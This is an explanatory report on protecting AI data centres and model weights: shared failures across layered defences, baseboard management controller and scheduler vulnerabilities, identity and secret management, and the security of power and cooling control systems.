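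The experiment covered only one task, the programs had at most 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson claimed only that using several versions may be less reliable than multiplying their failure probabilities predicts, not that it is useless. Some supporters of the method attacked the work, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing them of making inaccurate statements about it. Littlewood and Strigini looked back on experiments of this kind and concluded that systems with several versions were on average much more reliable than single versions, but much less reliable than they would have been if the versions had failed independently.

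More data may not show whether layers fail independently in the most critical systems. In the NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent when the required failure rate is extremely low.

The question has become practical again because language models make extra versions of a program easy to produce. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with generating many programs from one specification. Two security controls written by the same model may well share more faults than programs written by two people working independently, but Knight and Leveson's figures can't show how many more.

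In a data centre, having separate teams is not enough, because two teams may each configure a firewall and both misunderstand the same confusing setting.

### Layers that differ on purpose

Littlewood and Strigini describe three ways to make layers less likely to fail together. Separation keeps the layers from sharing causes of failure, for instance by giving them different power supplies, networks and staff. Forced diversity makes the layers different, in the hope that a flaw in one is absent from the other. Thiergart and colleagues apply this reasoning when they require traffic between sites to pass through two encryptors from different suppliers. With tailored diversity, the designer learns where one layer is weak and picks another that is strong there. Separation can at best make the layers fail independently, while both kinds of diversity can, at least in theory, make them fail together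 less often than independent layers would.

How can two layers be better than independent? Littlewood and Strigini use intrusion detectors as their example. If A and B are two detectors, then

P(both miss) = Q_A × Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

θ_A is the chance that A misses a particular attack, and Q_A, the chance that it misses the next attack, is the average of θ_A over all the attacks that might come. θ_B and Q_B are the same for B. The covariance, cov, is positive when A and B tend to miss the same attacks, which makes the chance that both miss higher than Q_A × Q_B, and negative when A tends to miss the attacks that B tends to catch, which makes it lower.

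Suppose half of all attacks use stolen passwords and half exploit software flaws. Detector A misses 10% of the password attacks and 50% of the software attacks, so it misses 30% on average. The operator adds a second detector that also misses 30% on average. Multiplying the two averages gives a predicted miss rate of 9% for the pair.

If the second detector has the same strengths as the first, the pair misses 1% of the password attacks and 25% of the software attacks, or 13% overall. If its strengths are reversed, the pair misses 5% of each kind. These figures assume that the two detectors' misses are independent within each kind of attack. The second detector has the same average score in both cases, but the first pair misses more than twice as many attacks. An operator who buys the two detectors with the best overall scores may therefore end up with a poor pair, and Littlewood and Strigini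 complain that published tests often give only overall scores.

### What the layers of a data centre share

In an AI data centre, several layers can fail together if they share a login system, a supplier, an administrator or a service that reaches across them, so these shared dependencies deserve particular attention.

A login service shared by the office network and the weight enclave weakens the firewall between them. The storage, the job scheduler and even the door locks may rely on the same service, in which case an intruder who controls it can get past all of them. Giving the enclave its own login service removes this shared weakness only if people can't reset their enclave passwords through their office email.

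A single supplier can put the same flaw in several layers. If one company makes the outer firewall, the inner firewall and the remote-access system, one faulty piece of code may open all three. The company's update service may also reach all of them. Thiergart and colleagues ask for a diverse supply base "where feasible", and the qualification is reasonable because staff who must learn two products make more configuration errors than staff who know one well. A second supplier is probably worth the trouble where two layers guard the same route to the weights, but much less worthwhile for two servers that do unrelated jobs.

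An administrator who can change the firewall, approve software and delete the logs is a common cause of failure for all three controls. A thief can bribe, threaten or deceive that person, who can also make an honest mistake. Hiring a second administrator with the same powers makes this worse, because a thief then needs only one of the two. The second administrator helps only with separation of privilege, so that neither person can do all three things alone.

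Shared services are easy to overlook because people rarely think of them as security controls. They include backup systems, update systems and clocks. Computers use the time to decide whether a credential has expired, and investigators use it to put records from different machines in order, so an attacker who can change the clocks may weaken both access control and the investigation. Layers can also share parts of a building, so a fire in one cable duct could cut off both the network and the cameras.

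Knight and Leveson point out that hardware engineers look for ways that several parts could fail together and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on luck. A data centre operator can check every pair of layers on a route to the weights in the same way, by listing the accounts, suppliers, people and services that each layer depends on. Anything on both lists is a reason to expect less added protection from the second layer.

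### Attackers choose where to push

A failure probability such as one in ten suits a pump better than a defence against spies, because intruders study their targets and look for places where the gaps in the layers already line up. For this reason, many security specialists have doubted that probability applies to deliberate attacks at all.

Littlewood and Strigini answer that attackers may know what they intend to do, but the defender doesn't know who will attack, when or how. The attackers are also uncertain, because they don't know everything about the system. Probability can describe this uncertainty without the same attack having to happen many times. This seems right, but it doesn't give the defender actual probabilities. Littlewood and Strigini admit that past statistics are almost no help in predicting a single attack by a hostile government.

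Attackers can also exploit a weakness that the layers share. In the example of the two detectors, an attacker who learns that both are weak against software flaws will use only those, and the pair's failure rate rises from 13% to 25%. If the detectors have opposite strengths, the pair misses 5% of either kind of attack, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing. Differences between layers therefore matter more, relative to the number of layers, when an attacker chooses methods deliberately.

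More seriously, intruders can keep the access they have gained. The one-in-10,000 figure applies to a single attempt that has to beat all four layers. Intruders often get past the first layer, stay there and work on the second for as long as they like. If each try at a layer has one chance in ten of succeeding, they need ten tries per layer on average and 40 for all four. Defenders benefit from multiplying the odds only if they notice the intrusion and push the intruder back, for example by cancelling stolen credentials and rebuilding compromised machines.

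Detection is therefore part of a layer's value. Suppose an intruder has a 30% chance of setting off an alarm while defeating each layer. With one layer, the defenders get an alarm 30% of the time. With four, they get at least one 76% of the time, provided the alarms don't all fail for the same reason. A layer that only delays intruders briefly may still be worth having if it is hard to cross undetected and someone will respond to the alarm.

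### When another layer does harm

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in his theory of "normal accidents" that some technical systems are so complicated, and their parts so tightly connected, that small failures will eventually combine in ways nobody foresaw. Safety devices don't necessarily prevent this, because they add parts and connections of their own. Knight and Leveson likewise mention that redundancy can lower a system's reliability because there are more components to fail.

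A large training cluster seems to fit Perrow's description, because one failed server can halt thousands of accelerators. Every extra control can also block valid requests. If each of four layers wrongly blocks 1% of valid requests, nearly 4% of them fail. A new control may also give an intruder a way in, as a monitoring system does if it can send commands to the servers it monitors.

A new security product can make a poorly defended office safer but a well-defended enclave less safe, because attackers may get in through the product itself. Suppose an office's existing layers fail one time in 100, and the product would stop nine out of ten of the intrusions that now get through. It removes a risk of 0.9 in 100, or about one in 111. If the chance that an attacker gets in through the product is higher than that, the office is safer without it. At an enclave whose layers fail only one time in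 10,000, the product helps only if that chance is below about one in 11,000.

Perrow's argument applies more strongly to some layers than to others. A device that only caps outgoing data and has no credentials for other machines adds little complexity, and an intruder who takes it over gains little beyond the ability to remove the cap. A program that must log in to everything it protects is far more dangerous. Operators should prefer the first kind, particularly near the weights, and demand much better evidence before installing the second.

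Security layers that rely on people bring different problems. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear plants. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could reduce security. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, sorts the argument into three problems. The first is common-mode error. A second engine helps an aircraft if the first stops, but it could also catch fire and destroy the plane. Similarly, each new guard might be working for the terrorists. The second is social shirking, when people do less because they expect others to act. The third is overcompensation, when people who feel safer take bigger risks.

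The same problems can arise in a data centre. If two engineers must approve each program before it enters the weight enclave, each may skim the code, assuming the other will read it properly. A company that feels safe behind an outbound limit may give more people access to the weights.

Several specialists replied to Sagan. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, thought that redundancy in Sagan's sense had little relevance to nuclear security. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted Sagan's warning but showed that the result depends heavily on the assumed numbers. In one of Sagan's illustrations, a lone guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards are completely ineffective. If each new guard instead lowers the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level,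 the force's effectiveness never falls to zero. If the reduction is 5%, the force soon becomes almost 100% effective and stays that way until it is very large. No public data showed which assumption was right.

Bunn also argued that adding guards can solve some of the problems it creates. A force of five facing three attackers is in serious trouble if one of the five is a traitor, but a force of 20 is not. A larger staff can also make sure that nobody is ever alone with something critical. But Bunn added dangers that Sagan had left out. Managers rushing to hire may overwork existing guards, check new ones less carefully and train them for less time. Interviews suggested that all this was already happening at some American plants.

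Ghaffarzadegan tested Sagan's ideas in a computer simulation. Common-mode error caused security to fall as the guard force grew, and shirking made the fall worse. Overcompensation left the system more exposed to common-mode error but did not reduce security by itself. This is weak evidence, because the model assumed that managers' ability to supervise guards stayed the same as they hired more. A site that expands its supervision along with its staff might avoid most of the problem.

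The exchange suggests giving second reviewers and extra guards different work from their colleagues, but it doesn't show that adding them is a mistake. If one engineer checks whether a program can send data out of the enclave and another checks whether it could damage the model, neither can assume the other has done the job. The operator can also plant harmless faults in the code from time to time and count how many each reviewer finds. Bunn recommended testing guards the same way, with exercises in which mock attackers try to break in. He wanted independent teams to design the exercises, because guards are unlikely to look hard for evidence that they leave the work to each other.

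## The systems that manage the servers

An AI data centre has too many servers to manage individually by hand, so administrators use supervisory systems to start jobs, issue accounts, store passwords and install firmware across thousands of machines. These systems, and the networks that carry their commands, make up the management plane. Most of them need privileged access to whatever they manage. This access makes them dangerous to have near the model weights, but the operator can't run the data centre without them.

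An intruder who takes over the supervisor doesn't have to break into each server separately, because every server already accepts the supervisor's commands. The intruder's commands also look ordinary. If an intruder restarts 500 machines as sabotage, the records may be identical to those of an administrator restarting them for maintenance. Some supervisors also work beneath the operating system, where a server's own security software can't observe them.

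### A second computer in every server

A baseboard management controller (BMC) has its own processor, firmware and network address. According to the slides *BlackHat2026 LightsOut* (2026), the BMC's memory and storage run on standby power, so it keeps working while the server is switched off.

The BMC lets an administrator read a server's temperature, power draw and fan speeds, and use its screen and keyboard remotely. The administrator can also turn the server on or off, change its start-up settings, install firmware, or attach a virtual disk and start the server from it. In *IPMI bug in BMCs found after 22 years, exposes 24,000-plus servers*, an executive told SC Media that controlling the BMC is close to having physical access. The comparison seems fair, because whoever chooses what a server starts from can usually take over its operating system and then get any weights the server handles,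 unless special hardware withholds the decryption keys from software it doesn't recognise.

Malicious BMC firmware is stored on a separate memory chip, so reinstalling the operating system or even replacing the disks doesn't remove it. In 2019 the firmware security company Eclypsium demonstrated that such firmware could stay on a rented server after one customer's rental ended and affect the next customer, as it recalls in *A Historic First*. Many companies rent whole AI servers in this way.

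Antivirus software on the server is of little use against a compromised BMC, but the controller's traffic still crosses a network where other equipment can record it. Eclypsium's further claim that network monitoring cannot detect a compromised BMC therefore seems too strong, and the company sells protection against the problem.

That network is supposed to be separate. Guo and Tomlinson describe an "out-of-band" network that connects the BMCs to the management zone and carries no user traffic. In practice, many servers share one network port with their BMC, and after a reset the BMC may take an address on whatever network that port is connected to. In Network World's *Out of band, out of mind*, HD Moore, co-founder of the security company runZero, says this kind of mistake is the usual reason BMCs are exposed to the internet.

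An intruder may also reach the BMC through the server itself. On many machines, the operating system can send commands to the BMC without a separate password. An intruder with full control of the operating system may therefore be able to go through the BMC onto the management network, even if a firewall blocks every direct connection between that network and the server's main one.

### CVE-2024-54085

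Server manufacturers often buy BMC firmware from specialists. AMI is one of the largest, and its MegaRAC firmware runs in millions of devices from manufacturers including Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Nvidia, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover*. In March 2025, Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, CVE-2024-54085.

The flaw was an authentication bypass, which lets an attacker act as a logged-in user without proving who they are. The firmware could wrongly treat an outsider as a source that didn't need to log in. Even a long, secret password gave no protection, because the attack skipped the BMC's password check. Anderson's second condition, that no request can avoid the monitor, was meant to exclude this failure.

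The vulnerability received the maximum severity score of 10.0. An attacker could install malware, alter firmware, or damage the motherboard by raising its voltage. In Eclypsium's worst case, an attacker who controlled a single baseboard management controller (BMC) could command the others on the same part of the management network and make all those servers restart endlessly. The operators would have to go to the machines to stop it.

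AMI fixed the flaw in two new versions of its firmware, but operators generally couldn't install these directly. Each manufacturer had to add the fix to the firmware for its own models and publish the result before operators could apply it. GIXtools' *AMI MegaRAC authentication bypass flaw is being exploitated, CISA warns* notes that applying it typically requires special software and downtime. When SecurityWeek reported the disclosure, Eclypsium had confirmed the flaw in servers from HPE, Asus, Asrock and Lenovo, but only HPE and Lenovo seemed to have joined AMI in publishing advisories. The Stack's *CVSS 10 bug in baseboard firmware exploited in the wild* later gave a longer list that included Gigabyte, NetApp and Siemens.

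On 25 June 2025, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. It was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* (2025) gives the disclosure date as 11 March, 106 days before the listing. Federal agencies had until 16 July to apply a fix or stop using the product.

Censys, which scans the internet for exposed machines, counted 4,110 devices in early July that appeared to run MegaRAC. It couldn't determine their firmware versions, so the figure doesn't show how many still lacked the fix. It is also unclear who had used the flaw. The entry in NVD, the US government's database of software flaws, gives dates and a required action but doesn't describe an attack. There is no public evidence that anyone used the flaw against an AI data centre.

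### What researchers found in 2026

One of the most widespread BMC weaknesses has no patch because it is part of the design of IPMI 2.0, a standard protocol from 2004 for sending commands to BMCs. A BMC that uses IPMI 2.0 will send anyone who asks a hash of an account's password, which is a scrambled version that an attacker can test guesses against. The attacker tests these guesses on their own computers, so there are no failed logins to set off an alarm.

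In May 2026, the security company Lava found 36,872 BMCs reachable from the public internet. Of these, 24,650 gave out password hashes before login, according to The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026). More than 30% of the hashes came from passwords that Lava judged recoverable because they were on common word lists or followed a predictable factory format.

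Some of these machines belonged to AI companies. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) describes an American company that rents out accelerators, where both of the servers tested still had their factory passwords. The manufacturer, Supermicro, had long ago switched from one password for every server to a different one printed on each chassis. But Lava estimated that eight accelerators could try every possible factory password in about an hour. The provider closed the exposure after Lava reported it, and Supermicro promised to consider longer passwords on future hardware.

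Operators can remove the hash problem by turning off IPMI and using Redfish, a newer standard. But Redfish has had flaws too, including CVE-2024-54085, so operators still need to keep BMCs off the internet.

In research presented in August 2026, Moore counted 123 vulnerabilities across eight suppliers. When he included the new flaws, the share of BMCs on internal networks that an intruder could enter without cracking a password rose from about 12% to about a third. The sample came from runZero's customers, who may not resemble the operators of AI data centres, and runZero sells software that finds exposed equipment. Still, an operator has little reason to assume its own BMCs are much safer. runZero withheld the technical details while manufacturers prepared fixes.

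Moore singled out OpenBMC, open-source firmware that Google, Intel, Nvidia and Supermicro all use in some products. In September, a runZero researcher writing as todb (2026) disclosed critical authentication flaws in it. A data centre that buys from several of these companies for diversity may have the same faulty code in all its BMCs. But Cloudflare, which runs a worldwide network of servers, chose OpenBMC partly because its engineers could inspect the firmware and repair it faster than a supplier would. Shared code is therefore a good choice for an operator whose engineers can patch it themselves, but less so for one that has to wait for each manufacturer's fix.

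In April 2026, Cisco fixed an authentication bypass in its server controller that let an outsider change any user's password, including the administrator's. Help Net Security's *Cisco IMC auth bypass vulnerability allows attackers to alter user passwords (CVE-2026-20093)* (2026) reports that Cisco builds many of its other appliances on the same servers, including the one that manages its firewalls. If that appliance exposed its controller, an intruder could use the same flaw to take over both a server and the system that manages the firewall in front of it. Nobody was known to be exploiting the flaw when Cisco fixed it.

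Flaws that only an administrator can use can make temporary access permanent, so they matter even though an administrator can already do almost anything. Security testers at CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, found such a flaw in Supermicro's BMC firmware, and Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* lists "permanent compromise of the controller" among the possible effects. An intruder who has a stolen administrator password for one afternoon could leave behind code that still works after the operator changes the password.

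### Job schedulers and Kubernetes

The programs above the BMCs decide which servers run each piece of software. Slurm, common in clusters that resemble supercomputers, keeps a queue of jobs and gives each one a set of accelerators. Kubernetes starts and replaces containers, packages that hold a program and the files it needs. AI data centres increasingly use Kubernetes, particularly for services that have to stay available.

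An administrator of either system can start, stop and move other people's work. An intruder with these powers would gain most by starting a program on a machine that already has access to the weights. The storage system would receive an ordinary request from an approved machine and may therefore allow it. An intruder can also cancel every job, use the accelerators for other work, or make a training job run slightly altered code, which could go unnoticed for weeks. A Kubernetes administrator can usually also read the passwords and keys that the cluster stores for its programs, so a compromise may spread to databases and other systems outside the cluster.

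If an intruder takes control of the scheduler, the signature checks in a weight enclave limit the damage, because the intruder can only choose among approved programs. This works only if each server runs the checks itself and the scheduler's administrators cannot turn them off. The enclave should also have its own scheduler, since a shared one creates the same weakness as a shared login service.

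Orchestration software can also expose the BMCs it controls. Ironic, part of the open-source OpenStack project, installs operating systems on physical servers by sending commands to their BMCs. Only system administrators could use its direct method of sending raw commands. But OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) explains that users who had permission only to deploy a server could also send raw commands through the deployment steps. This violated Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, because the developers had guarded one path to a dangerous function and left others open.

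Virtual machines also have supervisors. In the summer of 2026, the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks new threats, drew attention to two flaws in vCenter, VMware's system for managing virtual machines. One was an authentication bypass. The other, in the part that receives log messages from other machines, could let a sender run code on the supervisor. Even a service that only collects information can give an intruder control of all the virtual machines if it runs on the same machine as the supervisor.

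### Accounts, secrets and updates

An identity service confirms who people and programs are. Its administrator can create accounts, add them to groups, reset passwords and remove a second authentication factor that a user has lost. An intruder with these powers can log in as any user, and the logins will look valid on every other system.

Many identity services confirm a user's identity by issuing a signed digital statement, which other systems accept without checking again. An intruder who copies the signing key can forge these statements, and the identity service will have no record of the login. Resetting everyone's password doesn't help, so the operator has to replace the key and make every system reject statements signed with the old one. It is safer to keep the key in a hardware device that signs statements on request but never releases the key. An intruder may still misuse the device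 while they have access to it, but they can't copy the key to use later.

Programs need credentials too, for instance to open a database or decrypt a checkpoint. Developers who have nowhere to keep these credentials tend to paste them into code, where they may remain for years. A secret store holds them instead and gives each program only those it needs. The store's administrator decides which program may have which secret, so an attacker who takes over the administrator's account can get the credentials for many systems at once.

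Keeping secrets in one store means a single breach could expose them all, but it is probably still safer than scattering them, as long as the operator guards the store as strictly as the most valuable thing it unlocks. A store can replace a secret automatically and record every request for it, whereas scattered secrets are hard to count, let alone replace. An enclave therefore needs a separate store, because the research network's administrators shouldn't be able to hand out the keys to the weights. The store also depends on the identity service to verify who is making each request, so the two provide less independent protection than they appear to.

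The administrator of a firmware update system chooses which version to install on which machines. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes the danger for BMCs, which can receive new firmware even when the server is off. The company's researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware and wrote nine working attacks. An attacker who compromised the central update system could reach every server of a given model.

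Signed firmware is the main defence. The manufacturer signs each version with a private key, and the BMC rejects any version whose signature doesn't match, so an intruder who steals an administrator's password can't simply install their own code. Three weaknesses remain. An old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so the BMC must also reject versions older than the one installed. The manufacturer may lose control of its key. The update process may also contain a mistake. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-18849* (2026) describes one in IBM's edition of OpenBMC that let an administrator run unauthorised code under certain conditions.

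### Protecting administrators' access

In an alert on hardening BMCs, CISA (2023) said that organisations often overlook strong credentials, firmware updates and separate networks. One reason is that many equipment lists omit BMCs. SC Media quotes a security executive who says BMCs almost never appear in a normal vulnerability scan. An operator has to find them all before any of the following measures can work.

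A separate management network prevents an intruder who controls an office laptop or a customer's job from reaching a BMC's login page. This matters most when the BMC has an authentication bypass, because the network separation is then the only barrier. The management network should have no route from the internet, and each BMC should use its own port so that a reset can't move it onto the wrong network. The operator should also block traffic between BMCs, which is rarely needed. Otherwise, an intruder who captures one BMC can reach all the others over the management network.

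Cloudflare reports using these measures together. Its management network is not exposed to the outside, and administrators enter through "jump hosts", a few closely monitored machines that check their identity and permissions. Cloudflare disables the accounts that come with each BMC, changes the remaining passwords regularly, and logs all BMC activity. It also restricts which commands a server's software can send to its own BMC, to block attacks from within the server.

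The administrator's computer needs the same care. Someone who reads email and opens documents on the laptop they use for administration may pick up malware. Once the administrator has logged in with every required proof of identity, the malware can send commands through the open session without stealing a password. A dedicated workstation has no email or general web access, and the jump hosts accept connections only from such machines. Administrators dislike carrying two computers, and some will look for ways to move files between them, so the operator should provide an approved way to do so.

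Short-lived credentials limit how long an intruder can use a stolen one. A credential that expires after eight hours, rather than a year, stops working well before the intruder is noticed, which typically takes two weeks. An intruder who is still on the administrator's machine can steal the next credential, however, so the measure works best together with a clean workstation. The operator can also issue a credential for a single task, so that an engineer who needs to restart a failed server can restart that server but not change its firmware.

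One person's login shouldn't be enough to run the most serious commands. Guo and Tomlinson recommend a technical mechanism that requires final human approval for critical actions. Their example is moving a model into service, but changing the signing keys or updating every BMC at once also seems to need the same approval.

An intruder with an administrator's rights will probably try to delete the evidence. Each system should therefore send its records, as they arise, to a separate system that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change old ones before a set date. The separate system should have different administrators, with accounts from a different identity service. Otherwise the same person could erase both the original and the copy. The intruder can still stop new records from leaving, so an alarm should go off if a server suddenly stops sending them. Compromised firmware may also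 send false records, so it helps to record traffic on the network equipment as well, where the BMC can't control what is recorded.

### Giving up remote control

Blocking all remote access to the BMC might seem safest, and it may be practical for a few machines that hold an especially valuable key. It would be very expensive in a training cluster, where hardware fails so often and someone would have to go to the rack each time.

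Urgent patching would also be slower. Suppose a site has 10,000 servers and a technician needs 15 minutes to update each BMC by hand, for a total of 2,500 hours. Twenty technicians working eight hours a day would need nearly 16 working days, or roughly the three weeks that American agencies had for CVE-2024-54085. With remote management, two engineers might finish in a few nights. Updating by hand would also give 20 people physical access to servers that contain the weights, which is a separate risk.

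But an intruder could use the same systems that let two engineers change 10,000 servers in a few nights. An operator can reduce this danger by limiting how fast commands take effect. For example, a gateway in front of the BMCs might let through no more than 50 restarts or firmware updates an hour. This would hardly affect ordinary repairs, but an intruder would need 200 hours, more than eight days, to reach every server. Two people acting together could raise the limit in an emergency. The gateway must be separate from the update system, because otherwise an intruder who took over that system could remove the limit.

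Even without an attacker, updating every BMC at once is dangerous, because a faulty update could disable the whole site, including the means of repairing it. Engineers therefore usually try an update on a small group of machines and wait before continuing, which leaves the other servers open to attack for longer. The right length of wait depends mostly on whether an attacker can reach the BMCs, so a site with a well-isolated management network can take more time to test than one whose BMCs are on the internet.

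Tight controls on administrators create a similar problem in a crisis. If every login needs a fresh credential from the identity service, nobody can log in when that service is down, and an intruder may have taken it down on purpose. Operators usually keep a few emergency accounts that work without the service. These accounts have permanent passwords and broad access, which the other measures all try to avoid. The operator can keep the passwords in a safe that two people must open together, set an alarm to go off whenever an account is used, and change its password afterwards.

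Operators have to do some recovery by hand. A compromised BMC told to replace its own firmware may report success and keep the old code, so someone has to rewrite the chip directly from a clean copy or replace the motherboard. A site therefore needs spare parts, trained people and copies of the firmware that no supervisory system can alter.

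## The control systems for power and cooling

Power and cooling have their own supervisory systems. These are part of operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment. Unlike a wrong command to a database, which may lose data, a wrong command to a pump can damage machinery or injure someone.

The Foundation for American Innovation argues that operational technology (OT) needs more attention when the attacker may be a state. SecurityWeek reports that Lava Labs ranks insecure facility management systems only sixth among ten risks and counts them among the problems that are easier to detect and recover from. That seems right for a sudden blackout, which everyone notices, but not for slow damage to equipment.

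### From a sensor to a valve

Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) is the usual way to run machinery spread over a large site. For example, a sensor measures the temperature of the water that cools a row of servers. A programmable logic controller, a small, rugged computer near the equipment, compares the reading with a target such as 30 °C. If the water is too warm, the controller opens a valve or speeds up a pump. It does this continually and automatically.

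The SCADA system collects readings from all the controllers and displays them to an operator, who can send commands back, for example to lower the target or start a spare pump. The cooling usually keeps running if the display fails, because the controllers keep using their last targets. But an intruder can change those targets through the SCADA system or override them by compromising a controller.

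Engineers often sort this equipment into the levels of the Purdue model, which CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) also uses. The right-hand column gives examples for a data centre.

| Level | Function | In a data centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and the devices that act | Thermometers, leak detectors, valves, pump motors, circuit breakers |
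| 1 | Local controllers | The controller of one chiller, pump unit or battery system |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | The operator's display for the cooling plant or the electrical rooms |
| 3 | Supervision of the site | The building management system and the archive of past readings |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Maintenance orders, capacity planning, email |

Chillers produce cold water for the building. In liquid-cooled halls, a separate loop carries coolant through metal plates on the accelerators, and a coolant distribution unit transfers the heat from that loop to the building's water. Switchgear switches the power supply between the grid and the generators. Uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs) provide battery power until the generators start, and power distribution units divide the supply among the racks. Fire detection usually has its own control panel, which can release extinguishing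 gas and, in some buildings, shut off power or ventilation. A false fire signal may therefore stop the servers even if the power and cooling systems are secure.

### How quickly a rack overheats

Lava Labs mentions the extreme thermal sensitivity of dense accelerator clusters. Simple physics gives an idea of the time available:

t = m × c × ΔT ÷ P

Here t is the time in seconds before the water becomes too hot, m is the mass of water in kilograms, c is the heat needed to warm one kilogram of water by one degree Celsius (about 4.2 kilojoules), ΔT is the temperature rise the equipment can tolerate, and P is the heat output of the servers in kilowatts.

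Suppose a dense rack produces 120 kilowatts of heat, its share of the cooling loop holds 200 litres of water, and the water is allowed to warm by 20 °C. If the chillers stop while the pumps keep running, the water reaches that limit in 140 seconds. With a 10-kilowatt rack and the same amount of water, it would take 28 minutes.

If the pumps stop, the accelerators can heat only the coolant already in contact with them. For example, if a one-kilowatt accelerator's cooling plate and the liquid inside it absorb as much heat as 150 millilitres of water, they would warm by 30 °C in about 19 seconds. A site with large tanks of cold water and battery-powered pumps has much longer before its accelerators overheat.

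Accelerators normally slow down and then switch themselves off when they get too hot, so a loss of cooling is more likely to halt a job than to destroy the chips. But an operator can't expect staff to read an alarm, find the cause and reach the right valve in two minutes, so whatever protects the equipment during that time has to work automatically.

### Old protocols and outside technicians

Many industrial controllers carry out any correctly formed command sent by a machine on their network. Their protocols date from a time when only trusted equipment could connect, so they don't check who sent a message or whether someone changed it on the way. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* describes a study in which CISA asked operators why they still used such protocols when secure versions have existed since the early 2000s.

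Cost was a primary reason, because upgrading a component could cost as much as the original and sometimes required licence fees too. Operators also feared that an expired certificate, the digital document that proves a device's identity, would cause equipment to reject a critical safety message. Others worried about delay, because some electrical protection messages must arrive within three milliseconds and checking a signature takes time.

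CISA interviewed water, transport, chemical, energy and food companies, so the findings may not all apply to data centres. For example, the objection about delay is serious for the relays that disconnect a faulty cable but weak for a chiller, which responds over seconds or minutes. Many operators also thought that secure communication meant encrypting everything, which would make faults harder to trace. CISA recommends signing messages broadly, which proves their origin and leaves them readable, and encrypting only sensitive data such as passwords.

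The equipment's age makes the problem worse, as an operator may replace its accelerators several times during the life of one chiller. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA and Partners Publish Zero Trust Guidance For OT Security* summarises a joint American guide on zero trust for OT, which also lists limited opportunities to install patches and equipment that records very little. An update may require stopping a pump, and demand for cooling stays high throughout a training run. Sites with spare units can update one unit at a time. New AI data centres have new equipment, but it may still use the old protocols to communicate with other building systems.

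Manufacturers often maintain their products remotely, so the company that supplied the chillers may have an account that leads directly to their controllers. The operator then depends on that company's passwords and laptops as well as its own. Cisco's *Securing Data Center Gray Space* (2026) names vendor access, fragmented ownership and poor visibility of what is connected among the difficulties of these networks. ("Gray space" is the industry's name for the areas that contain power and cooling equipment.)

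*State of CPS Security*, a report by the security company Claroty, found that 18% of more than 174,000 pieces of data centre infrastructure, over 32,000 devices, were one network step from exposure to the internet. The share was highest for power distribution units, at 41%, and cooling systems, at 32%. These devices aren't necessarily open to attack, since an intruder would first have to get through whatever stands between them and the internet. Facilities Dive lists vendors' remote access and connected IT systems among the indirect routes. Claroty sells protection for this equipment, but its figures suggest that keeping a controller off the internet isn't enough to secure it.

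### Flaws in a battery card and a cooling controller

In June 2026, Claroty's *New Research Reveals Vulnerabilities in Data Center Equipment* reported flaws in two widely used products. The first was a Vertiv network card that lets administrators manage UPS batteries remotely. According to SecurityWeek's *Critical HVAC and UPS Vulnerabilities Could Let Hackers Disrupt Data Centers*, one flaw in the card let an attacker bypass the login and another let the attacker run code. Together they could give an outsider control of the device that keeps the servers running in a power cut.

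The second product was Trane's Tracer SC+, a controller for heating, ventilation and air conditioning. It also had a login bypass and a flaw that let outsiders run code. NVD's *CVE-2026-28255* (2026) records another basic weakness in the Tracer line, credentials built in by the manufacturer. A strong password policy gives an operator little protection if the product also accepts these credentials.

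Both manufacturers fixed the flaws before Claroty's announcement, which describes what attackers could do but doesn't report an actual attack. GCVE's *CVE-2025-46412* (2025), a public vulnerability record, dates the disclosure of a Vertiv flaw to 20 May 2025, more than a year before the announcement. Anyone could have read about the flaw during that time, and any site that hadn't updated its cards remained exposed.

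Software that monitors power and cooling equipment can have similar flaws. A CISA advisory describes a flaw in one such product, Schneider Electric's EcoStruxure IT Data Center Expert, that could let an outsider run code without logging in. Attackers could exploit it only if the operator had turned on an unencrypted web interface that is off by default. Disabling unused services would have protected a site even before the flaw was discovered.

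### Stuxnet and the false readings

Stuxnet, the best-known attack on industrial controllers, hid the damage from the people responsible for the equipment. Researchers discovered the malicious program in 2010. It attacked centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Centrifuges separate uranium by spinning gas at very high speed, and they break if they run at the wrong speed or pressure. The plant's control network had no internet connection, so the program probably arrived on a USB stick or a contractor's computer. Press reports have attributed Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, but neither has officially acknowledged it.

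Stuxnet took over the Siemens controllers that ran the equipment. Ralph Langner, a German control-systems specialist who analysed the code, found that one version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop. The plant looked normal to its operators while the program damaged the centrifuges. Because the machines wore out or failed over a long period, the staff could easily have blamed poor manufacturing.

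The false readings entered the system at a lower level than anything the operators could see, and the plant's normal control program received them too. A second display or alarm wouldn't have helped if it took its data from the same controller. An independent safety reading therefore needs its own sensor and its own route to the person or device that acts on it.

An AI data centre already has many temperature sensors outside the cooling system, because accelerators measure their own temperature. If the cooling controller reports water at 30 °C while thousands of chips are growing hotter under the same workload, something is wrong. The chips' readings usually travel through the servers' management network, so an intruder would have to falsify both sets of readings consistently. The operator loses this advantage if both sets go through one monitoring server, because a failure there could affect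 both.
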